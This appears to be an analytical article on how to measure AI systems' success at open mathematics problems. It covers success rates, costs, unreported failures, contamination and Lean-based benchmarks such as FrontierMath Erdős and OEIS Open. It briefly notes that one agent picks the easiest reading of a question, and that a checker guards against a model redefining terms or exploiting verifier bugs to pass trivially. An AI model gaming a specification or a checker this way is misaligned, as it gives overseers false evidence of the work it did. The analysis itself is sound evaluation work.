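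The counterargument is that the level of the solutions has plainly risen. In October 2025, AI was finding solutions that other people had already published. In January it solved a minor problem with known methods, and by April it had found a new approach to a problem that specialists had tried and failed to solve. A month later, it refuted the unit distance conjecture. Bloom accepts much of this. He exempts that conjecture and Problems 146 and 183 from his criticism. All three are famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers, and he calls their solution by AI "a watershed moment".

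This reply is convincing, but it relies mainly on what experts say about particular problems and hardly uses the wiki's totals. The totals are consistent with it. In February, Scientific American knew of at least two cases in which a language model had produced an original, valid proof for an unsolved problem with little human input, and by the end of June the wiki listed 57 problems under AI standalone. But some of those 57 results were partial or unverified, and more people were also trying.

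Even a crude count is useful, because if people and AI systems solve the easiest problems first, the remaining ones are harder on average, and even a steady rate of solutions would suggest improvement. The rate on Bloom's site has gone up. At the end of October 2025, 420 of its 1,105 problems were no longer open, and by August 2026 the number was 565 out of 1,217. That is an increase of 145 in about ten months, compared with 111 changes of status in the 20 months before September 2025. The comparison is rough, because the later figure includes problems that Bloom added after somebody had solved them, and both figures include old solutions and purely human work.

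The best evidence that the level of problems AI solves is rising comes from 68 Erdős problems that Bloom selected for difficulty and interest. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre by August 2026, when all 68 were open. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to the list that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. The list counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, so some of the credit may belong to people, but problems from that selection are unlikely to have been forgotten questions that nobody had tried.

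## Why counts of solved problems can mislead

For a fixed list such as Bloom's 68 problems, we can ask what fraction AI has solved, but most counts of AI solutions have no such list behind them. Tao raised this in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In the essay that followed, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he states the disputed claim as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some non-trivial success rate. People who fill in each "some" differently can accept every announced result and still disagree about what AI can do.

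Tao writes that most of the evidence does not come from controlled conditions. People announce successes but not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the answer was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom group these complaints under reporting bias, undisclosed costs, human guidance and contamination. They add that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems. Counts can also mislead because some problems are wrongly labelled "open" and because problems with computer-checkable solutions are overrepresented. Most of these biases make AI look better than it is, but a few make it look worse.

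### Failures that nobody reports

If a company tries its model on many problems and announces only the ones it solved, the public doesn't know how many it tried. The announcement looks the same whether the model solved ten out of twenty or ten out of two thousand. This makes the model look more reliable than it is.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted the same day that there was no news on how many other problems OpenAI had spent as much on without solving. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, though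 it had not spent much on each.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, published a post the next day titled "Look at everything that OpenAI failed to prove!" His follow-up on 23 August, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. Calegari did not know how much of an insider his source was and allowed for confirmation bias, but he said the number was within the range he expected. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) converted it into a success rate of about 2 per cent. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the conjectures it tried, which is consistent with the rumoured rate.

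Even if the 500 is right, 2 per cent could be too low, because a company that publishes only its best results leaves out its lesser successes as well as its failures. One of Calegari's readers had heard that OpenAI also had plenty of unreleased results. If so, it may have solved some of the other 490 problems. Calegari said he did not know how to allow for this, but he thought AI could by then generate a huge number of results good enough for a reasonable journal, if not a great one.

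The day after OpenAI's October release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate. Three days later, Leech and colleagues reported that the company had tried 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a success rate of about 9 per cent.

### Why neglected problems dominate the totals

Suppose somebody tries an AI system on 600 neglected problems and 60 central ones, and it solves 10 per cent of each, which is 60 neglected problems and 6 central ones. The system is equally good at both kinds, but 91 per cent of the problems it solved are neglected because 91 per cent of the problems it tried were neglected. A critic who saw only the solutions might wrongly conclude that the system can solve only obscure problems.

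The table keeps the success rate on neglected problems at 10 per cent and varies the rate on central ones.

| Success rate on central problems | Neglected problems solved | Central problems solved (on average) | Neglected share of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 91% |
| 2% | 60 | 1.2 | 98% |

A system three times as successful on central problems as on neglected ones would still solve mostly neglected ones. If it were equally successful on both, neglected problems would make up 91 per cent of its solutions, and if it were five times worse on central problems, they would make up 98 per cent. So the large share of obscure problems among the early 2026 successes could not show, by itself, that AI was weak on central problems.

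A complete lack of solutions to central problems would be more telling, but only if you knew how many central problems people had tried. A system that solves 10 per cent of central problems would fail on all 60 only about 0.2 per cent of the time, but if people had tried it on just ten, it would fail on all of them about 35 per cent of the time. Nobody has this information for Erdős problems. Epoch AI points out that anyone can try them, so there will never be a full record of who used which model on which problem.

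Company announcements can distort the mix in the opposite direction. If a company with the system in the middle row published only its six central solutions, the system would appear to specialise in famous problems.

### Repeated attempts and hidden costs

The chance of solving a problem also depends on how many times people try. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>. When p is 2 per cent, ten attempts give an 18 per cent chance of success and 50 attempts give 64 per cent. The chance is the same whether one company runs the model 50 times or 50 hobbyists run it once each. The public hears about one solution and may assume that the model can solve the problem on request, when it would fail 98 per cent of the time.

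This formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in practice the chance varies widely between problems. Repetition helps a lot on problems that a model can occasionally solve, but not on problems that are beyond it. Adamczewski and Bloom report repeated attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with varying budgets and set-ups, on the conjectures Bloom had selected. The model resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one attempt out of three. It failed in all 172 attempts on a further 56 conjectures. If each of those attempts had had a 2 per cent chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about 3 per cent of the time, so the average chance was probably lower.

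The price of a successful attempt can mislead. In the same experiments, successful runs cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and resolved five conjectures, which is over $44,000 per conjecture.

In its August announcement, OpenAI gave only the cost of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) needed to find the solutions, which it said would be roughly $2,000. Willison took this as the cost for each problem, but it could also be the total for all ten. As thezvi noted, the full cost would include the failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model.

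If the rumour of 500 problems is right, and OpenAI spent as much on each failure as on each success, it spent about $1 million on computing on Willison's reading, or $100,000 per solution. On the other reading, it spent about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. Either may be a modest price for answers that specialists had wanted for decades, but it is 50 times what one would assume from the successes alone.

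### Human steering

People can contribute to an AI solution in ways that an announcement doesn't show. They choose the problem, write the prompt, and may decide which approach to pursue or which outputs to check. Adamczewski and Bloom think mathematically sophisticated users probably took part in many of the announced projects. Without the prompts and exchanges, outsiders can't tell how much human insight guided the search, so the system may look more autonomous than it was. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs.

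Some of the prompts companies have released contain encouragement and not much mathematics. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's prompt for one successful proof used some of the quirky tricks engineers have discovered for coaxing chatbots. Willison quotes a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography work in which the researchers told the model they were "not looking for low hanging fruit". This kind of help matters for anyone trying to reproduce a result, but it doesn't supply the idea for a proof.

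Some evidence also suggests that the August results did not depend on expert steering. Alpöge gave Anthropic's Claude Fable the same ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five of them within 24 hours. He described the runs as totally autonomous. But the choice of problems was itself a hint, because Alpöge already knew that an AI system had solved all ten.

### Credit for the newest model

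Unless somebody tries older models on the problems a new model has solved, nobody knows when AI first became able to solve them. Readers naturally assume the ability is new when a company announces the solutions alongside a new model. This assumption tends to exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next and can make steady progress look sudden.

Alpöge's experiment was a partial check on this. Fable, a different model from OpenAI's new one, solved five of the ten problems. Alpöge thought the two models had found basically the same argument for only one of the five, which makes it less likely that Fable had picked up OpenAI's proofs. According to thezvi, both Fable and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also proved another of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician who has worked on Epoch AI's benchmarks, said this fitted his suspicion that the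 new model was not a step change beyond Sol. He attributed the August results partly to a concerted effort by OpenAI to get the most out of its models.

But Alpöge's test also had a selection effect, because he began with ten problems that AI had just solved, whereas OpenAI had to find those ten among everything it tried. A model that can solve half of a preselected group might solve a much smaller fraction of the original pool. For this reason, thezvi thought OpenAI would have been more responsible if it had run Sol with a similar budget as a control.

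About a month before the announcement, Yuen tried GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, on the question he had worked on as a graduate student, and it made little progress. That was one informal attempt, so it is weak evidence that the newer models were better.

### Old ideas and wrong labels

Contamination is a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a full solution from its training data. At the other, it combines known techniques in a new way, which Adamczewski and Bloom accept can be legitimate research. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls between the two. Choosing problems that are really open rules out only the first extreme. Readers who assume that everything in an AI proof is new will overestimate the system's originality.

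One of the August results, on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, seems to fall in between. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* objects that OpenAI's paper presents one step as its first innovation, though it had appeared prominently in a decade-old paper that OpenAI did not cite. The step applies the Mellin transform, a standard tool of analysis, to a family of functions that mathematicians use to prove upper bounds on the density. The critic is sure that the older paper was in the model's training data. It probably was, though the model could have thought of using a standard tool without it. Either way, the objection concerns one step of the proof, so the final bound could still be new.

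Wrongly labeling a problem "open" is a more serious error, because the entire solution may already have been published, as with the ten Erdős problems of October 2025. This error is probably most common among neglected problems, because few people know the relevant papers.

A small number of wrong labels can inflate a count considerably. Suppose that 30 of the 600 neglected problems in the earlier example, or 5 per cent, already have published answers. A system that is good at searching might find all 30. If it also solved 10 per cent of the remaining 570 problems, or 57, its total would be 87, and about a third of those solutions would be old.

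Some problems are also easier than their reputation suggests. Scientific American reports that AI companies keep finding easy problems "disguised as hard ones" as they search the literature for conjectures their models can prove. Sutherland suggested to the magazine that a problem's reputation for difficulty may last because it discourages experts and students from trying to solve it. Among problems considered hard, AI is most likely to solve the ones whose difficulty people have overestimated, so the solved problems will be easier, on average, than unsolved ones with the same reputation. A list of famous solved problems can therefore lead readers to overestimate how hard a problem AI can solve.

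### The pull towards problems a computer can check

Many of the early successes were on problems that are short to state and easy to write in Lean. *Accelerating mathematics* observes that Erdős problems are always easy to state, even when they are hard to solve. The ones that AI had solved with Lean by then usually had proofs of a page or two that used no advanced machinery. Lean's mathematical library, meanwhile, lacked hundreds of the definitions that modern research uses. The post gives the example of the Langlands programme, a set of mostly unsolved conjectures about objects called automorphic representations. AI systems can't prove a conjecture in Lean if it can't be stated there.

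As a result, counts overrepresent combinatorics and elementary number theory. The same bias can also hide ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean when the argument depends on standard theorems that the library lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that, for this reason, scores on their benchmark may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

By August, OpenAI's model had produced ten results, ranging from coding theory to operator algebras, and had written each argument in Lean. All ten answered questions that people had already stated precisely. But much of research consists of finding the question, and counts of solved problems don't include this. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt, who writes that in his work discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

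### What a single central result proves

One objection is that a single central result is enough to show what an AI system can do, even if we don't know how many problems it attempted. A system that has proved a conjecture specialists had tried and failed to prove for decades is capable of such a proof, no matter how many other problems it failed to solve.

This is correct, and it is why unreported failures matter less here than in medicine. A useless drug will occasionally appear to work by chance, so a company that runs many trials and publishes only the best one can mislead people about whether the drug works at all. A valid proof stays valid even if the system failed on 490 other problems. However, the reply holds only if the system supplied the main ideas itself. If a mathematician steered it, the result shows only what the two could do together.

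A single result also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a month's budget on one conjecture would want to know whether the odds of success are one in ten or one in a thousand.

One success also doesn't show whether AI is an efficient way to solve problems. The statistician Nate Silver, whom thezvi quotes, asked how the August results compared with what human mathematicians would have produced with the same resources and strong incentives. That comparison is hard to make, partly because mathematicians don't usually publish their failures either. If the rumoured rate of 2 per cent is roughly right, it could still be impressive for problems on which experts had made no progress for at least ten years.

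Finally, one success doesn't show which other problems the model can solve. Brown said that in August it could not yet solve any of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, but he did not name the other major problems it had failed to solve. A list of them would show whether the failures were concentrated in particular fields or among problems that seem to need a new theory.

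## Runs over whole lists of problems

To account for unreported failures, some researchers have run an AI system on every problem in an existing list and published the overall results. This gives a real success rate, but only for that system, budget and list.

### 700 Erdős problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how many answers survived each stage of checking:

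| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

Aletheia produced nothing that passed its own check for 488 problems. Nobody graded its work on those problems, so the team may have missed some correct proofs. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then narrowed the 212 remaining answers to 27 serious candidates, working quickly at the risk of some misjudgements. A smaller group of experts vetted the 27. Of the 200 answers with a definite grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though they had passed Aletheia's check.

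Another 50 answers were correct but did not address the intended question. Usually a term was ambiguous because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses. In their paper on Aletheia, Feng and colleagues add that the model tends to choose whichever reading is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see at once that Erdős meant something else. A few questions were themselves misstated. Aletheia correctly answered the nontrivial question that the site listed as Problem 75, but outside experts then noticed that Erdős had misstated the problem in the paper the site copied it from.

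Mathematicians could disagree even about whether a proof was correct. Five of them graded Aletheia's original proof for Problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected that an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". The five could not agree, so the team published a proof from a different run.

### Why some accounts say five new solutions

Four of the 13 solutions were new. Aletheia fully solved Problems 652 and 1051 and answered one part each of Problems 654 and 1040. The other nine problems had already been solved. Aletheia found its own proofs for Problems 397, 659, 935 and 1089, and found published solutions for the remaining five.

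The team originally counted five and eight, with Problem 935 among the new ones. Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's site, then pointed out that the part Aletheia had answered was almost identical to a question in Problem 367. He had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November, twelve days before the run began. His comment was too recent to be in the model's training data, and according to the logs, Aletheia had not opened the page. The team concluded that Aletheia had found the construction independently but not first, and moved Problem 935 to the rediscoveries on 5 February 2026.

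Later accounts differ depending on which version they follow. Liu and *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper about translating research papers into Lean, both give four new solutions. Jiang and colleagues use the older split of five and eight. DeepMind's paper on Aletheia, dated six days after the correction, gives four as the number but lists five problems, including 935.

The count of new solutions was once as high as nine. It fell to four only because people kept finding earlier solutions, not because any proof turned out to be wrong. It could fall further, since the team thinks it plausible that people found the remaining four answers years ago and didn't bother to publish them.

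Some of these answers are simple, such as the one to Problem 654, which the team graded as negligible in novelty. Erdős asked whether, among any n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample by putting half the points on each of two perpendicular lines, symmetrically about the crossing. From any point on one line, the n/2 points on the other come in pairs at equal distances, so they give only about n/4 different distances. No point therefore has more than about three quarters of n distances in total. Aletheia used powers of 2 as the distances from the crossing on one line and powers of 3 on the other, which ensures that no four points lie on a circle.

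Erdős had called this conjecture "perhaps too optimistic". He had also posed a version in which no three points lie on a line, which rules out Aletheia's construction. Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

Four out of 700 is a success rate of about 0.6 per cent. Thirteen out of 700 is 1.9 per cent, but Jiang and colleagues warn against treating this as the rate at which Aletheia proves results. For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia only cited or summarised other people's work.

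### 353 statements in Lean

A proof in Lean avoids arguments about whether a step is rigorous enough. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., May 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that works entirely in Lean. The team ran it on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and others had by then added to Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of conjectures written in Lean.

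The system is called AlphaProof Nexus. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, describes how it searches for a proof:

1. It keeps a shared pool of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps where parts of the argument are missing.
2. A language model takes a sketch from the pool and revises it, using Lean's error messages as feedback. It can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover.
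3. Another language model ranks the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system is more likely to develop the ones that rank highly.
4. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes the final check.

The system resolved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5 per cent, including two questions that had been open for 56 years. Computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem. The system made about 39 attempts for every success, so if each attempt cost $300, each resolved statement would have cost nearly $12,000.

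Nine statements are not nine problems, however. Formal Conjectures often splits a problem into parts or includes variants of it, and each has its own statement. Adamczewski and Bloom later went through the nine and found that they belong to seven problems:

| Problem | What the system settled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | The problem itself | Resolved |
| 26 | A weaker variant, which it disproved | Resolved |
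| 741 | Two of three readings of one part | Marked as solved, but one reading is still open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Still open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Still open |

Only the first four problems in the table are unambiguously resolved, although all nine Lean proofs are valid. Reporting nine solved Erdős problems therefore more than doubles the number of unambiguous resolutions.

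A result about a variant of a problem can look better or worse than it is. A weaker variant of a conjecture claims less, so proving it usually leaves the original open. But disproving it also disproves the original, because the original implies it. Problem 26 counts as resolved because a weaker variant was disproved, which is a stronger result than disproving the original directly.

The answer to Problem 741 depends on which definition of "density" is used. For some sets, the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set doesn't approach a single value as N grows, so mathematicians use the highest value it keeps approaching (the upper density) or the lowest (the lower density). AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remains open, and a Lean proof can't show which version Erdős meant.

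The 353 are also statements, so dividing the recount's seven or four by 353 doesn't give a success rate for whole problems. That rate requires the number of different problems among the 353 statements, which must be smaller.

The problems were on the list because people had already written them in Lean. According to The Decoder, the system's successes were concentrated in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is well developed and problems break down into manageable pieces. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that mathematicians who used the system sometimes learned about their problems from failed attempts too, because they could go straight to the gaps in the incomplete proofs.

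### 492 conjectures about integer sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the primes. It resolved 44 of them, or 9 per cent. In August 2026, Adamczewski of Epoch AI turned the same 492 conjectures into a benchmark called OEIS Open and tried newer language models on them.

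His basic agent is much simpler than AlphaProof Nexus. A model gets a command line, a text editor, some mathematical software and a tool that shows its remaining budget. It succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $50. Adamczewski also ran models on a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200.

| System | Conjectures | Limit per conjecture | Success rate |
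|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | Not fixed at $50, but similar cost per solution | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | $200 | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |

Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points to the success rate, with no clear sign of levelling off at $200. Neither a more elaborate agent nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers made a difference.

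The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved cost an average of $10 each, but this excludes the 345 it failed to resolve. If each of those cost the full $50, the total came to about $127 per solution. If someone wants the answer, that is still cheap compared with a mathematician's time.

Adamczewski thinks most of the 492 conjectures have received little attention, though he says the available data can't show how interesting mathematicians find them. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific author of conjectures, proposed 37 per cent of the 492. For 47 per cent of the 492, the OEIS entry on the underlying sequence lists no links or references.

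This list was also a less natural sample than the 700 Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures and had Gemini choose 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and well suited to automated proof. They then dropped eight for technical reasons, leaving 492. Nobody chose the conjectures after seeing which ones AI could solve, so 30 per cent is the true success rate on those 492. But the selection favoured conjectures that a system like AlphaProof Nexus could handle, so the rate would probably be lower on the full 2,649.

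Some solutions may also be to the wrong problem, because a Gemini-based agent translated the conjectures into Lean and could have made mistakes. People reviewed the translations of the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus resolved and found no errors. Adamczewski did not check the rest, and he expects that some are mistranslated and that those are easier to solve. The risk is lower for integer sequences because the statements mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program, its total fell only from 147 to 144.

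The benchmark is also biased toward understating what AI systems achieve. Showing that an obscure conjecture implies a famous open one, such as the Collatz conjecture, would often be the most anyone could prove about the obscure one for now, but the benchmark counts this as a failure.

A high success rate on OEIS Open is therefore weak evidence that AI systems can solve important problems. On Bloom's 68 selected Erdős problems, the best of five AI systems scored 3 per cent and the others scored zero. Even a success rate on the 700 Erdős problems averages results on forgotten puzzles with results on famous conjectures.

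### Why the early rates are out of date

OEIS Open gives the clearest evidence of how quickly these rates change, because the conjectures stayed the same. The language model that wrote proofs for AlphaProof Nexus came out in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May. The newer model resolved more than three times as many conjectures at a similar cost per solution. The improvement may not be entirely due to the model, because the set-up also changed. Adamczewski suggests that models may do better with simple tools than with an elaborate search designed for them.

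The 0.6 per cent figure, from December 2025, is even older. Feng and colleagues note that the model they used on the Erdős problems was substantially weaker than the one DeepMind had by January. By early February, other people had used language models to solve six problems that Aletheia had failed to solve, including 728. Their models may not have been better, since many users could try repeatedly while Aletheia made a single sweep. But the 700 problems also included the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model refuted in May. The 0.6 per cent rate is a fair measure of what one agent did in one week of December 2025, but a poor estimate for the models of late 2026.

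Old lists become less reliable as people publish solutions, which limits the obvious remedy of running each new model on the same list. The models that Adamczewski tested had finished training before Tsoukalas and colleagues published their proofs, so they could not have memorised those proofs, but later models might. Adamczewski proposes removing every conjecture resolved before a model's training ended and comparing all the models on what is left. The remaining conjectures will tend to be harder, so a new model could score lower on them than an old model did on the full list, even if the new model is better.

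## Benchmarks made of open problems

Most of these runs used problems chosen for convenience. Aletheia tried those listed as open on Bloom's site, and AlphaProof Nexus tried those that volunteers had already written in Lean, so a solution could be very significant or hardly significant at all. In August 2026, Bloom instead picked 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest, about a tenth of the Erdős problems then open. He and Adamczewski turned them into a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced on 1 September.

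### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

All 68 conjectures had to pass Bloom's journal test. One is the Erdős–Straus conjecture that 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1 for every whole number n above 2. Another is that every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it.

Bloom tried to keep the conjectures independent, so that settling one would not immediately settle another, but the selection still reflects his own tastes. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of members have the same sum. He accepts that a single insight might answer all seven, though that would surprise him. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has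 a separate conjecture for each value. A full answer would therefore resolve three conjectures, or 4 per cent of the benchmark, which is more than any model scored in September.

A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access or human help, but it can use mathematical software and the offline collection of papers from OEIS Open, which stops at 2022. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the statement in the benchmark, from Lean's standard axioms. Without this check, a model could redefine one of the terms so that the conjecture became trivially true.

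Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models under these rules. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 per cent. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none. In further runs, Astra resolved the same two conjectures ten times out of ten, so its lead probably wasn't luck, although two against zero alone would normally be thin evidence that one model is better than another.

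The score depends on where the spending limit falls. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each instead of $300. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only the solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. That excluded a third solution, a $405 disproof of Problem 1. The correction is imperfect because the running total of spending shown to Astra was too low, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct total.

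### The five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, often with bigger budgets, bringing the total to five conjectures resolved at least once. They spent more than $220,000 on computing, about $20,000 of it on the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
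| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's problems that was still open. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every possible selection has a different total. The powers of 2 work, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, where the largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. The best sets that anyone had found got it down to about 22 per cent of 2<sup>n</sup>. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that some set gets below any given fraction, however small. The proof doesn't show how many numbers the set needs, though Bloom thinks a little more work would probably establish that.

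Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a network, or graph, so that any two points joined by an edge have different colours. Erdős, András Hajnal and Szemerédi considered infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable. You can make any n points of such a graph two-colourable by deleting a few edges between them, and the number of deletions needed grows extremely slowly with n. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the growth is slow enough.

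Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide the sum of at least one pair from a set of n different whole numbers. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that there must be at least about log n such primes. Erdős later asked several times for a proof that the minimum number of primes grows faster than log n. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n, far more than he asked for. When n is a million, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000.

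Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A tree is a connected graph with no loops, and the conjecture says that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every possible tree with k points. This is easy to prove for graphs with twice as many edges. Astra's proof of the full conjecture is short, and Bloom calls it elegant. It counts the neighbours of the first point in every possible ordering of the graph's points. The average of these counts is the average number of edges at a point. An inductive argument then shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the graph, this average is at most k − 2. But a graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges has a higher average, so no tree with k points can be missing.

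Problem 571 is about how many edges a graph with n points can have without containing a particular smaller graph. When the smaller graph is two-colourable, the maximum is often roughly n raised to some power between 1 and 2. Erdős and Miklós Simonovits asked whether every fraction from 1 up to but not including 2 is the right power for some smaller graph. Mathematicians had proved this for many families of fractions, and Astra proved it for every fraction in that range. Bloom thinks this is the most difficult of the five solutions, and that it will take people some time to work out how it relates to the earlier work.

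### Why Astra solved some problems every time and most never

Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts on these five conjectures and in none of its 172 attempts on 56 others. The outcome depended mostly on the problem. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 7 per cent, the probability of all six attempts on Problem 74 succeeding would be less than one in a million.

Problems 74 and 126 seem to have been well within Astra's abilities. After a quick look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of Problem 74 use three different arguments, and that the four proofs of Problem 126 also use three. A problem with at least three fairly short solutions was probably easier than its history suggested. The two disproofs of Problem 1, by contrast, are essentially the same.

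It is harder to say how many of the 56 were nearly within reach. Astra had about three attempts at each, and if it could solve a conjecture one time in five, it would still fail in all three attempts about half the time. But there can't have been many like Problems 548 and 571, each of which Astra solved once in three attempts. If it had a one-in-three chance per attempt on even three of the 56, it would have failed to solve any of those three only about 3 per cent of the time.

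By 29 October, eight weeks later, Epoch AI's list of solved problems had reached 17 of the 68, 12 more than Astra had solved. Many of the solutions came from the October release that OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. That release was not a run under the benchmark's rules, so its results are not comparable with Astra's 3 per cent, but they do mean that many of the problems Astra failed on were not far out of reach for AI. Epoch AI's description of AI breakthroughs on such problems as "real but still fairly uncommon" applied to the models it had tested by 1 September, at $300 per problem.

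### How much harder Lean makes it

Epoch AI uses the unit distance conjecture to show how much work it can take to write a proof in Lean. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. The paper could cite the theorem, but the Lean version had to derive it from first principles. On FrontierMath Erdős, a model would have to pay for all of this work out of its $300 budget.

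Astra's successes are consistent with Lean filtering out proofs of this kind. Bloom describes the arguments for Problems 74 and 126 as elementary and the one for Problem 548 as surprisingly short. But current models may just be best at finding elementary proofs, with or without Lean.

OEIS Open provides a partial check because it also requires Lean proofs and uses similar tools. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resolved none of Bloom's 68 problems but did well on OEIS Open's little-studied conjectures, so they can evidently write Lean well enough to turn many of their ideas into finished proofs. Difficulty may not explain the whole difference in results, though, because statements about integer sequences depend much less on mathematics that Lean's library lacks.

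### Problems whose answers a program can check

Epoch AI's other benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a property researchers call a generator–verifier gap. For example, it can be extremely hard to find two primes with a given product, but anyone can multiply them to check. The benchmark uses a separate checking program for each of its 50 or so problems instead of Lean. Some of these programs do little more than put numbers into an equation, while others need specialised mathematical software.

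Epoch AI says it doesn't use Lean because some of the problems are hard to state in it, because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at writing Lean, and because Lean may have obscure bugs that an AI system could exploit. But custom programs also have faults. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It also accepts strong numerical evidence in place of a proof for some problems. For example, a system that could quickly factor large enough numbers would almost certainly have made a general breakthrough, but no number of examples would prove that it had.

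The biggest drawback is that a program can't confirm that something doesn't exist, as Romik illustrated with the Riemann hypothesis. A program could never have accepted Astra's answer to Problem 74, that no graph of a certain kind exists. In FrontierMath Erdős, a false conjecture is just as solvable as a true one.

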